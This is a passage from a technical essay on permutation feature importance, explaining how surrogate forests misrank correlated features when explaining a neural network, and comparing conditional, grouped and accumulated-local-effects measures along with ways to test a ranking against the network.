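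The forest does output 0.7 there, so the score describes the forest correctly, but it is a wrong estimate of the function that the forest was meant to learn. Hooker and colleagues distinguish between using permutation importance to describe one fixed model, which they call a "model audit", and using it to learn about the underlying function, and say that they are concerned with the latter. A surrogate's ranking is an example of the latter even when the goal is to audit the network, because the forest is only an estimate of the network.

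Linear models don't have this problem, since their slope is the same everywhere. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues prove that the total importance of feature j on the training rows, averaged over all shuffles, is

2·bⱼ²·Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where bⱼ is the fitted weight and x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. Divided by the number of rows, this is the familiar 2b² for a standardised feature. The formula doesn't contain the correlations between features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that large bias requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

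### A simulation with ten known weights

Their main simulation tests this with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the function is linear, its true scores follow from the weights:

| Features | Weight | True permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
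| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 each |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 |

Hooker and colleagues generated 2,000 rows and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on them. For each model, they ranked the features by permutation importance on the training rows. They repeated this 50 times and averaged the ranks.

When the features were independent, the rankings from all three kinds of model matched the true order, including the five-way tie. Hooker and colleagues then gave x₁ and x₂ a correlation of 0.9. The linear model's ranking stayed the same, but the forest and the network both ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger weight.

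In a variant, Hooker and colleagues lowered the weights of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and used between 100 and 5,000 rows. The error disappeared in the larger data sets when correlations were weak. When they were strong, more data reduced the error, but x₁ and x₂ never fell to their correct average rank of 4, counting from the least important.

Extrapolation explains how an irrelevant feature can gain importance, but not why two equally relevant features both gain it. In forests, Hooker and colleagues suggest a second cause. Because x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together, their combined signal is stronger than that of two independent features, so the trees split on at least one of them more often.

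The network's predictions were instead unstable outside the data. When Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the two-feature problem, the outputs varied much more between networks in the empty corners than along the diagonal. Such errors can be positive or negative, but squaring keeps them from cancelling out in the importance score, so the instability tends to raise the scores of correlated features.

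### A rerun in which the network did better

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test with different software, again using 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest again gave x₁ and x₂ too much importance. But the network's scores, like the linear model's, stayed close to the scores for independent features, which are the correct reliance values.

The difference most likely comes from how each group trained its network. Borgonovo and colleagues used MATLAB's fitnet function. According to MathWorks' *Fit Data with a Shallow Neural Network*, the standard fitting network has 10 hidden units, and training stops when the error on a validation set shows the network starting to overfit. Hooker and colleagues used the nnet package in R. According to R Documentation's *Fit Neural Networks*, the default settings include no penalty on large weights. The function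 also takes no validation set.

| Setting | R network | MATLAB network, with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 20 | 10 |
| Adjustable weights, with ten inputs | 241 | 121 |
| When training stops | By default, after at most 100 iterations | When error on a validation set stops improving |
| Rows held back to decide when to stop | None | 15% |
| Ranking of x₁ and x₂ at a correlation of 0.9 | Too high | About right |

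A smaller network that stops training early is more likely to stay close to a straight line, which is also correct outside the data because the true function is linear. On new rows, the MATLAB network's mean squared error was about 0.01, the same as the variance of the noise, so the network had learned the function almost perfectly.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Borgonovo and colleagues say they trained their models as in the original study, so they may have changed the number of hidden units to match. Training each network with the other's settings would show which difference matters. The test also favours networks that stay nearly linear, and a network that has learned a curved function could extrapolate much worse.

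### What the rerun implies for surrogates

The forest in the rerun is almost a surrogate for the network, because the outcomes it was trained on are nearly identical to the network's outputs. Noise makes up only about 1% of the outcome's variance, and the network predicts the outcome with an R² of 0.99. The forest's R² on new rows was 0.85, within the range that Hemenway and Wolfe reported for their surrogates of DeBERTa. Yet its importance ranking put x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, while the network relied on all five about equally.

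So the two models can agree fairly well on the data and still disagree on the rows that determine permutation importance. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, similarly finds that a close match in predictions doesn't imply a match in attributions, the scores for how much each input mattered. It recommends validating a surrogate on the kind of analysis it will be used for. For permutation importance, that means checking fidelity on shuffled rows.

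### Training the surrogate on shuffled rows

An ordinary forest can't learn what happens in the empty corners, because nobody can observe the outcome for a pregnant man. A surrogate can, if the analyst has access to the network:

1. For each feature, make a copy of the training rows and shuffle that feature in the copy.
2. Run the network on the shuffled rows and record its outputs.
3. Train the surrogate on the original and shuffled rows together.
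4. Measure fidelity separately on original held-out rows and on a fresh shuffle of each feature.
5. Calculate permutation importance on the fresh shuffles.

In the running example, this means the surrogate trains on the original rows and three shuffled copies. In two of the copies, x₁ or x₂ is shuffled, which breaks the link between those features in half of the training data. A surrogate that splits the weight equally between x₁ and x₂ has a mean squared error of 0.025 on the original rows and 0.26 on the combined data, about ten times as much.

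Splitting on x₂ also becomes less useful to the trees. On the original data, a first split on x₂ lowered the variance by 0.575, nearly as much as the 0.637 for x₁. On the combined data, a first split on x₂ lowers it by only 0.144, while the reduction for x₁ stays the same. The method works even when x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, because shuffling one column makes the two differ.

As the number of features grows, a smaller share of the rows separates any given pair. With 20 features, only 2 of the 21 sets of rows do, so the analyst may need extra shuffled copies of the most strongly correlated features. For 10,000 original rows, one copy per feature already adds 200,000 queries.

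Some evidence suggests that extra queries make surrogates more reliable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) used single trees to imitate a random forest trained on 1,000 rows. Raising the maximum number of artificial rows at each node from 10,000 to 1 million made the trees much more stable between repetitions. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model of diabetes risk and also found them more stable than trees from an older method, which had fewer rows for estimating each branch. But neither experiment ranked features by permutation importance, so they don't show how much extra queries would improve a ranking.

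The essay-scoring study could not use this method, because nobody can shuffle a text's cohesion score. When the method is possible, the surrogate may be unnecessary, since the analyst can calculate the network's own permutation importance from its outputs on the shuffled rows. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that importance measures should avoid surrogates, partly because the scores depend on how the analyst fits the surrogate.

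### When the network itself is erratic

Training on shuffled rows makes the surrogate match the network there, but it can't make the network's outputs sensible. The network has no training data in the empty corners either. Suppose the network in the running example has picked up an extra term and computes

f(x) = x₁ + 0.4·x₃ + (x₁ − x₂)²

On real rows, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, so the new term accounts for only 1.7% of the variance in the network's output. On shuffled rows, the two inputs can be far apart, and the term becomes large. The network's score for x₂ rises from 0 to 11.6 and its score for x₁ from 2 to 13.6, while x₃ stays at 0.32. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly on shuffled rows would have the same scores.

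These scores are correct by the definition of reliance, but they come almost entirely from combinations the network will hardly ever receive. A forest trained only on ordinary rows would probably give x₂ a far lower score, because its outputs are averages of training outputs and can't go beyond their range. Extrapolation can therefore make a surrogate understate the network's reliance on a feature as well as overstate it.

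Real networks can behave like this. In the California housing experiment, the network had not trained on homes from the poorest areas, and Eshbaugh attributes the linear surrogate's low fidelity for those areas to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour there.

Whether the network's response to unusual combinations of inputs should count depends on what the ranking is for. The response matters if people can change one entry on a loan application without changing the others. It is of little interest if the combination is impossible, such as an image whose density contradicts its size. Shuffling only among plausible values avoids these combinations but changes what the score measures.

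Zhu and Apley use another way to stay near the data, adding up the effects of many small changes to a feature. They found that this method and ordinary shuffling gave very similar rankings when the model extrapolated well, and that their method was more accurate when the model extrapolated badly. If the two rankings differ greatly, extrapolation may therefore be affecting the scores.

### Distilling the network into an additive model

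The summary of *Please Stop Permuting Features* recommends "model distillation methods" as one alternative to shuffling. Distillation means training a surrogate, and Hooker and Mentch have in mind additive models, like Tan and colleagues' sums of one curve per feature, rather than tree ensembles.

An additive model avoids extrapolation because its features don't interact. Shuffling x₁ changes only the value of the x₁ curve, and every shuffled value of x₁ already occurs in the data. It doesn't matter whether that value ever occurs together with the row's value of x₂.

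Hooker and Mentch point to the linear models in their simulation as an example of this approach. Those models did recover the right order, but the true function was linear, so the test was very easy. The running example gives a better idea of the method's strengths and limits:

- **The original network, x₁ + 0.4·x₃.** With enough rows, an additive surrogate fitted by least squares recovers the weights, and its scores are correct.
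- **The network with the extra term (x₁ − x₂)².** The best additive surrogate leaves out almost all of this term, which loses less than 2% of the variance on real rows. Its scores stay near 2, 0 and 0.32. They describe the network well for ordinary rows but miss its strong response to unusual ones.
- **A network that outputs 1 when two independent coin flips differ.** An additive surrogate gives both flips a score of zero, although the network relies on both. Its R² is also zero, so the fidelity check would catch the failure.

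Even a simple model can give inflated importance scores when shuffling a feature forces it to predict outside the data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data on Boston house prices, using the features and the product of every pair of them. Its R² on test data was 0.92, higher than that of their neural network (0.85) or their random forest (0.80). But when they shuffled a feature for residential zoning, that feature's score was about 220. If the features were independent, no score could exceed twice the variance of the model's outputs, a limit of about 169.

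The products caused similar problems for Shapley values. In the calculation for a house worth $8,800, the regression predicted a price of about minus $1 million. Extrapolation affected the forest much less because its predictions are averages of real prices, which can't be negative.

An analyst who wants a tree ensemble can still follow Hooker and Mentch's advice by using gradient boosting with trees that have only one split. Each tree depends on a single feature, so the ensemble is additive. It can still give x₂ some of the credit that belongs to x₁, but shuffling won't add errors from the corners that contain no data. In the later version of the paper, written with Zhou, they no longer include distillation among their main recommendations and prefer to redraw a feature from plausible values, retrain the model, or do both.

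### Detecting extrapolation with the TRIP test

An analyst who can't query the network can still check how far a forest is extrapolating. Foote and Krizanc (2025) propose TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation), which compares each shuffled row with the training rows that determine its prediction.

In each tree, a row's prediction comes from the training rows in the same leaf. The test measures the distance from the shuffled row to all of these training rows and averages it over the forest. A large average means that the prediction comes from distant data. Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the data before training and use it as a baseline:

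1. Shuffle the feature of interest and calculate the average distance for each row.
2. Shuffle the baseline column instead and calculate the distances again.
3. Subtract the second distance from the first for each row, and average the differences.
4. Swap the two distances at random within rows and recalculate the average difference, many times over.

The p-value is the share of these random averages that are more extreme than the real one. A small p-value means shuffling the feature moves rows unusually far from the data behind their predictions.

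Foote and Krizanc first tried the test on 500 simulated rows with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which depend on each other but have zero correlation, so a table of correlations would not have revealed the problem.

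In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, although all eight had the same weight and variance. The test gave the six correlated features low p-values and the other two median p-values above 0.75. Weaker correlations were harder to detect. When Foote and Krizanc lowered the correlation in one group to 0.25, the middle half of its p-values ran from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but permutation importance was only slightly inflated.

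They judged whether permutation importance was inflated by comparing it with conditional importance, which isn't a fair standard for reliance. In the first simulation, a perfect linear model with no extrapolation error would still give each correlated feature a permutation importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0.875. The gap alone therefore doesn't prove that the permutation importance is wrong.

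The test also becomes unreliable with many features, because distances between rows become more alike as features are added. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, the p-values for correlated features rose until the test could no longer pick them out. Changing the distance formula didn't solve this. Foote and Krizanc instead used sparse principal component analysis to combine the features into a few new variables, each built from a small number of the original ones. On prostate cancer data, they reduced 630 genes to seven variables. The three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between the two importance measures, but there were only 34 test rows, so the evidence is weak.

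A low p-value shows that the surrogate forest is predicting from distant rows, but its predictions may still match the network's if the network's output changes little over that distance. With tens of thousands of rows, the test could also flag very small differences, so it helps to check the distances as well as the p-values. Anyone who can query the network can measure fidelity on the shuffled rows instead, so TRIP is more useful for an auditor who has only a fixed file of scores, as in the COMPAS study.

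## Correcting for correlation with conditional and grouped importance

Shuffling one feature at a time creates unusual rows when features are correlated. Conditional importance avoids them by redrawing the feature from values that are plausible given the other features, but the resulting score doesn't measure reliance and can lower the rank of a network's main input. Grouped importance avoids them by shuffling correlated features together, which measures reliance on the whole group but not on each feature in it.

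### Shuffling within cells of similar rows

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl and colleagues set out a conditional score that uses the forest's own splits. To score x₁:

1. Choose the features to hold roughly fixed. They chose every feature whose correlation with x₁ was at least 0.2.
2. For one tree, collect all the cut points on those features.
3. Extend each cut across the whole data set, so that the cuts divide the rows into cells.
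4. Shuffle x₁ among the out-of-bag rows within each cell.
5. Measure the rise in the tree's error, and average it over all trees.

If a tree splits on x₂ at −1, 0 and 1, a row with x₂ = 0.4 can receive a new x₁ value only from rows with x₂ between 0 and 1.

Strobl and colleagues tried this on their 12-feature simulation, in which ordinary shuffling overrates the correlated features A, B, C and D. When they shuffled within cells instead, A and B scored about the same as E and F, whose weights are the same size. The scores of C and D also fell, but they were still higher than those of independent features with equal weights.

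Exact conditioning would not have produced that near tie. B, C and D together predict about 87% of the variance of A, so for the true linear function the exact conditional score is 6.6 for A and 50 for E. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the correlated features fixed.

The running example shows how much the width of the cells matters. Here the network computes x₁ + 0.4·x₃, and equal-sized cells of x₂ limit where x₁ can move:

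| Cells of x₂ | Network's score for x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shuffling) | 2 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.29 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.195 |

x₃ scores 0.32 in every case, so x₁ ranks first with four cells and second with eight. In a forest, the number of cells depends on where the trees split, so the analyst doesn't choose it directly. A tree that never splits on x₂ has only one cell, so x₁ keeps its full score.

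On real data, the changes in ranking can be small. Strobl and colleagues predicted whether 310 short protein fragments would bind to a target, using 104 chemical properties. Under conditional importance, one polarity measurement rose from 11th to 7th place and overtook two features that were correlated with influential features.

### Shuffling residuals

Another method, which Fisher and colleagues use in a measure called conditional model reliance, replaces the cells with a prediction:

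1. Train a model to predict x₁ from the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the real x₁ in each row to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its prediction, and use the sum as the new x₁.

In the running example, the best prediction of x₁ is 0.95·x₂. A row with x₁ = 1.2 and x₂ = 1 has a predicted x₁ of 0.95 and a residual of 0.25. Replacing that residual with −0.4 from another row gives a new x₁ of 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55, which is still plausible for x₂ = 1.

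*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) proves that these new values approach the correct distribution as the amount of data grows, if the prediction model is accurate enough and the residuals don't depend on the other features. Normally distributed data meet the second condition, but household spending probably doesn't, because it varies more among rich households than poor ones. Adding a rich household's residual to a poor household's predicted spending could produce a negative value.

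### Gaussian scores and knockoffs

Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate a similar failure with two features that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Shuffling residuals put some of the new points outside that range. To prevent this, they replace each value with the value of the same rank in a normal distribution, shuffle the residuals of these scores, and convert the results back through the ranks. No new value can then fall outside the feature's observed range.

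They prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the Gaussian scores of all the features are jointly normal, an assumption known as a Gaussian copula. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, however, say such models perform poorly in practice because the correlations are hard to estimate.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested knockoffs, artificial features that statisticians designed to select variables while limiting false discoveries. Swapping a feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged, so the knockoff has the same relationship to the other features as the original does. To score x₁, the analyst replaces it with its knockoff and measures the rise in error. In the Gaussian version, the analyst generates knockoffs from the Gaussian scores and converts them back to the original scale.

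In the simulation with ten known weights, x₁ and x₂ have true conditional scores of only 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, compared with 0.167 under ordinary shuffling. That puts them below x₇, which has half their weight and a score of about 0.04. With both methods, the estimates from the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the true values, while those from the random forest varied more.

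The two methods disagreed on the Boston housing data. For the regression that included products of features, the score for residential zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72 with Gaussian residuals, but only to 54 with Gaussian knockoffs. In theory both methods estimate the same quantity, so the 75-fold gap suggests that the assumptions don't hold for these data. An analyst who uses one method should check it against the other.

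Restricting the shuffle changed the forest's scores much less. But the forest's leading features were the share of lower-status residents and the number of rooms, while the neural network's were highway access and property tax. A forest's scores can therefore barely depend on extrapolation and still poorly indicate which features a network uses.

### Why the network's main input falls to second place

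The conditional score of x₁ is small because x₂ already determines most of its value. For a linear model, Zhu and Apley give the score as

2b²(1 − ρ²)

where b is the feature's weight and ρ is its correlation with the one feature it depends on. The factor 1 − ρ², the share of variance that the other feature leaves unexplained, is the only difference from ordinary shuffling. It is 0.0975 for x₁. The network's conditional scores are therefore 0.195 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 0.32 for x₃.

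The network's weight on x₁ is still two and a half times its weight on x₃, but the conditional scores now rank the inputs by unique information. Halving these scores and dividing them by the output's variance gives the values in the unique-information column of the opening section's table.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, with squared error, the conditional score of a well-fitted model approaches twice the accuracy lost by training a new model without the feature. The relationship is exact for a model that predicts perfectly. This result corrects an earlier theorem by Hooker and colleagues, which omitted the factor of two.

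Conditional scores solve the problem of unusual rows. For the network with the extra term (x₁ − x₂)², they are 0.235 for x₁ and 0.040 for x₂, compared with 13.6 and 11.6 under ordinary shuffling.

### Conditional scores for a surrogate

If the surrogate has split x₁'s weight between x₁ and x₂, redrawing plausible values doesn't undo the split. The next table gives conditional scores measured both by the change in output and by the rise in error against the network's original outputs.

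| Model | How importance is measured | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Either way | 0.195 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | Change in output | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.32 |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | Rise in error | 0.098 | 0 | 0.32 |
| x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | Change in output | 0 | 0.195 | 0.32 |
| x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | Rise in error | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

Measuring importance by change in output wrongly ranks x₁ and x₂ equally in the split surrogate, and assigns all of x₁'s importance to x₂ in the surrogate that uses only x₂. The rise in error is more informative because it correctly ranks x₁ above x₂ in the split surrogate and assigns x₂ no importance in either one. However, it can't recover x₁'s importance in the surrogate that uses only x₂, because changing a feature that the surrogate ignores has no effect on its error.

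The zeros for x₂ illustrate a property that Reyero Lobo and colleagues call double robustness. Suppose a feature adds no information about the target once the other features are known. They prove that its score then approaches zero if either of two things is right:

- **The model ignores the feature.** The new values can't change its predictions, however badly the analyst draws them.
- **The new values come from the correct conditional distribution.** The new rows, paired with their original targets, are then statistically the same as real rows, so the average error stays the same even if the model uses the feature.

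The split surrogate fails the first condition, so its score for x₂ depends entirely on the second. The score is 0 with exact draws. If the analyst instead shuffled within just two cells, x₂ would score 0.17 and x₁ 0.25, and the evidence against x₂ would largely disappear.

Dropping a feature and retraining has no such protection, because it compares two separately trained models whose errors have to cancel out. In a linear setting with normally distributed features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that using ten times as many training rows reduces the bias in a useless feature's score by a factor of about 100 with the conditional method, but only about 10 with retraining.

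### Testing whether a feature adds anything

An estimated score is rarely exactly zero, so the analyst needs a test of whether the true score is zero. The usual normal approximation fails for useless features because the random variation in their scores shrinks faster than the rate used in the formula. Reyero Lobo and colleagues instead use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each row's loss before and after the redraw. The false-positive rate is at most the chosen level plus the distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. With a 5% test and a distance of 0.02, it is at most 7%.

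They tried this on breast cancer measurements and added an artificial feature calculated from the real ones plus noise. The artificial feature had no information of its own, but they could make it as correlated with the real features as they liked. The Wilcoxon test identified real features as informative while controlling false positives on the artificial one. A more cautious test, which used wider error margins, did not identify any features as informative.

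For a surrogate, the target would be the network's recorded outputs, so the test needs no further queries. A positive result for x₁ is evidence that the network relies on it, provided the redrawn values are accurate and the features include everything the network uses. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't rely on x₁, since the surrogate may have used x₂ instead. The test also can't distinguish between exact copies, because neither adds information to the other.

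Some errors in the surrogate therefore can't be corrected by any score calculated afterwards. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) makes this argument about forests whose early splits are badly biased. In its example, the outcome is the sum of two features plus noise. These features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with three irrelevant features. The covariance with the outcome is then 1.6 for each irrelevant feature but 1.5 for each real one, so single splits favour the irrelevant ones. In forests trained on 1,000 rows, the irrelevant features had the highest impurity importance.

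Their alternative changes the training itself. Before evaluating a split, it reweights the rows at that node so that the candidate feature is roughly uncorrelated with the others. Heavier reweighting removes more of the correlation but leaves fewer effective rows, which lowers accuracy on ordinary data. An analyst who can query the network can address the correlation more directly by training the surrogate on shuffled rows, labeled with the network's outputs for those rows.

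### The objection that conditional scores are too low

Zhu and Apley think conditional scores are unsuitable for describing a model. As the correlation between x₁ and x₂ approaches 1, both features' conditional scores approach zero, whatever their weights, so a feature with a much smaller weight can rank above them. Zhu and Apley consider this as serious a problem as extrapolation and criticise Hooker and colleagues for recommending conditional scores over ordinary ones.

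Their own measure, based on accumulated local effects, works as follows:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals with equal numbers of rows.
2. For each row, set x₁ to the lower and then the upper end of its interval, keep the other features fixed, and record the difference in the model's output.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add the averages from left to right to get a curve for the effect of x₁.
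5. Take the variance of the curve across the rows as the score.

No row moves beyond its own interval, so the model makes predictions only near real data. In the running example, the curve for x₁ is a straight line with slope 1, and the scores are 1, 0 and 0.16. These are half the reliance values, so the ranking is correct.

The averaging in step 3 can hide interactions. If raising x₁ increases the output in half the rows and lowers it in the other half, the curve is flat. Zhu and Apley's full measure therefore skips the averaging and links individual differences from neighbouring intervals into many separate curves. It uses a tree to link rows with similar values of the other features. The score is the variance across all the curves.

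They tested it on 10,000 simulated rows with four features. Features a, b and c have separate effects of equal size, a and b also interact, and d has no effect. The correlation between b and c is 0.9. A correct ranking ties a and b for first, followed by c, then d. The scores below are square roots and can be compared only within a column.

| Feature | Neural network, shuffling | Forest, shuffling | Neural network, accumulated effects | Forest, accumulated effects |
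|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.31 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
| b | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.63 | 1.65 |
| c | 1.58 | 2.01 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| d | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Both models had an R² of about 0.97. Ordinary shuffling ranked c above b in the forest but well below it in the network, while accumulated effects gave essentially the same ranking for both. This agreement is encouraging for surrogates, because the forest was trained on almost the same values that the network produces.

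The method is also fast. On a laptop, the full measure took about three seconds per feature, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for 50 shuffles and at least 12 minutes for Shapley values.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tested two simpler scores based on local effects and judged them less favorably. One depended heavily on the width of the intervals and ranked the features poorly. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if the features were uncorrelated. They counted this as an error because their standard was conditional importance. If the standard is reliance, the equal scores are correct, since all five features have a weight of 1.

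Dividing by the variance in a feature that the other features leave unexplained also undoes the deflation. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes a version of this by Verdinelli and Wasserman. For x₁ it gives 0.0975/0.0975 = 1, the same score as accumulated effects. But because the divisor is so small, an error of 0.01 in the numerator changes the score by 0.10.

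These methods all describe the model they are applied to. In the surrogate that splits the weight equally, accumulated effects produce another false tie, with x₁ and x₂ each scoring 0.25.

### When unique information is the right target

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that a lower score for a correlated feature isn't always a distortion. They give the example of predicting house prices from the number of rooms, the floor area and the neighbourhood. Rooms and floor area provide largely the same information, while the neighbourhood adds new information. If the goal is to measure what each feature contributes beyond the others, rooms and floor area should score lower.

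The only rule they propose for every importance measure is that a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information beyond the other features. Conditional importance follows this rule. In theory, ordinary permutation importance does too if the model has learned the true function, because such a model doesn't use a feature that adds nothing.

Their aim is scientific discovery, where the model is only a tool for studying the data. An auditor usually wants to know about the network itself, and Zhu and Apley's objection is stronger for that purpose. Conditional scores would suit a hospital that wants to stop collecting one of a network's inputs and plans to train a new network without it. A low score for x₁ would show that x₂ could take over most of its role.

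The hospital would still have to be careful about dropping two inputs at once. If a network computes 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃, the conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ are only 0.049 each, so either looks dispensable. But if both were dropped, most of the network's output would be unpredictable, and only a score for the pair shows this.

### Shuffling correlated features together

Grouped importance treats x₁ and x₂ as a unit. The analyst copies both values from the same randomly chosen row, leaves x₃ unchanged, and measures the change in output. Each new pair of values has occurred in the data, so the correlation between them stays intact.

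Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025) note in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* that if a feature's effect simply adds to those of the others, its shuffled score is twice the variance of its contribution to the output. The same algebra works for a group. In the network, the pair contributes x₁, which has a variance of 1, so the group scores 2. In the split surrogate, the pair contributes 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, which has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.975, so the group scores 1.95.

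| Model | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₁ and x₂ together | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 0.32 |
| x₂ + 0.4·x₃ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.32 |

The individual scores range from 0 to 2, but the group's score hardly changes. Both surrogates correctly show that the pair matters about six times as much as x₃. Grouping also works for the network with the extra term (x₁ − x₂)². The group's score is 2.04 for that network, because x₁ and x₂ stay close together.

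The pair (x₁, x₂) is independent of x₃, so the limit that fidelity places on the scores of independent features applies to the pair as a unit, though not to x₁ and x₂ separately. Any surrogate with an R² above 0.961, even a forest, must therefore rank the pair above x₃.

If a group is still correlated with features outside it, shuffling it creates unusual rows again. The analyst can enlarge the group or redraw the whole group conditionally on the rest. When groups are independent of each other, ordinary and conditional shuffling give the same score.

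### Choosing the groups

The simplest way to group features is by how they were made. The yes-or-no columns for one category go in one group, and a combined feature goes with its components. In the essay-scoring study, an analyst could group cohesion strength and response completeness with other measures of length. The group's score would show how much the surrogate depends on length and related qualities, but not whether DeBERTa rewards cohesion.

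Groups can also come from the data, for example by joining every pair of features whose correlation exceeds a threshold. This can chain together features whose own correlation is below the threshold. If a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and so do b and c, the correlation between a and c could be as low as 0.62. Correlation also misses curved relationships, so a better check is to predict each group from all the features outside it. If the predictions are good, the groups are too small.

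Reyero Lobo and colleagues mention a related shortcut of keeping one feature from each group and discarding the rest. This makes the surrogate's ranking tidier, but the kept feature's name can mislead. If the analyst kept x₂ and discarded x₁, the surrogate would give x₂ the importance of the whole pair, although the network doesn't use x₂.

Grouping has other costs besides hiding which member is responsible:

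- **Effects can cancel.** In a network that computes x₁ − x₂, each feature has a reliance of 2, but shuffling them together gives only 0.2 because they rise and fall together. The group looks unimportant even though the network is very sensitive to each member.
- **Large groups have an advantage.** Ten independent features with weights of 0.2 score 0.08 each, well below the 0.32 of x₃. As a group they score 0.8 and rank above it.
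- **The analyst's choices affect the ranking.** Merging or dividing groups can move them up or down, so it is best to fix the groups before calculating any scores and to report the number of features in each.

### Matching the measure to the question

The opening section distinguished reliance, unique information and association. The analyst can measure association without conditional or grouped shuffling by fitting a separate model to the network's outputs for each feature alone and comparing how much of the variance each model explains.

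Conditional Shapley values don't answer any of the three questions. For the network in the running example, Zhu and Apley's formulas give mean squared conditional Shapley values of 0.32 for x₁, 0.23 for x₂ and 0.16 for x₃. The network doesn't use x₂, so ranking it above x₃ is wrong for both reliance and unique information. The score for x₂ is also well below its share by association.

| Question | Suitable measure | Order for the network in the running example | When only a surrogate is available |
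|---|---|---|---|
| What does the output respond to? (reliance) | Ordinary shuffling, or accumulated local effects if the model extrapolates badly | x₁, x₃, x₂ | Score correlated features as a group, and don't rank the members |
| What does a feature add to the others? (unique information) | Conditional importance | x₃, x₁, x₂ | Use the rise in error against the network's recorded outputs, and treat a score of zero as inconclusive |
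| What goes along with the output? (association) | Variance explained by the feature alone | x₁, x₂, x₃ | Use the network's recorded outputs directly, without the surrogate |

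## Testing the ranking against the network itself

An analyst who can query the network can test a surrogate's ranking by changing one input at a time and recording how the network's output changes. This immediately reveals whether the surrogate has swapped one feature for another, even if its R² is high. The analyst can also use queries to train the surrogate on better rows or to correct its scores afterwards. If the inputs can't be changed separately, the analyst can still test the whole procedure on another network built to ignore certain features.

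### Changing one input at a time

Correlated features are the most likely to be in the wrong order, so the test should begin with them:

1. List the features near the top of the surrogate's ranking. Add every feature that correlates strongly with one of them, however low it ranks.
2. Measure the network's reliance on each listed feature by shuffling it across a few hundred held-out rows.
3. Compare the results with the surrogate's scores on the same shuffled rows.

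In the running example, one row is enough to catch the swapped surrogate, x₂ + 0.4·x₃. For a row with x₁ = 1.2, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0.5, the network's output is 1.4, and it stays at 1.4 when x₂ changes to −1. The same change lowers the surrogate's output from 1.2 to −0.8. Over many rows, x₂ scores 0 on the network and 2 on the surrogate, although the surrogate's R² is 0.914.

If changing a feature changes the network's output, the network must use that feature. If the output stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the feature is unused, because the network may use it only in some rows. Suppose a network responds to x₂ only when x₃ is above 2, which happens in 2.3% of rows. About one in ten tests on 100 rows would include no such row, and x₂ would wrongly appear unused.

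Comparing the two sets of scores feature by feature is best, because a single rank correlation can hide a serious error when there are many features. If a surrogate with 61 features swapped the most and least important ones and ranked the other 59 correctly, its rank correlation with the network would still be 0.81.

Testing 20 features on 1,000 rows takes 21,000 queries, while testing one correlated pair takes 3,000. After the full test, the surrogate is useful mainly for showing thresholds and interactions that a list of scores leaves out.

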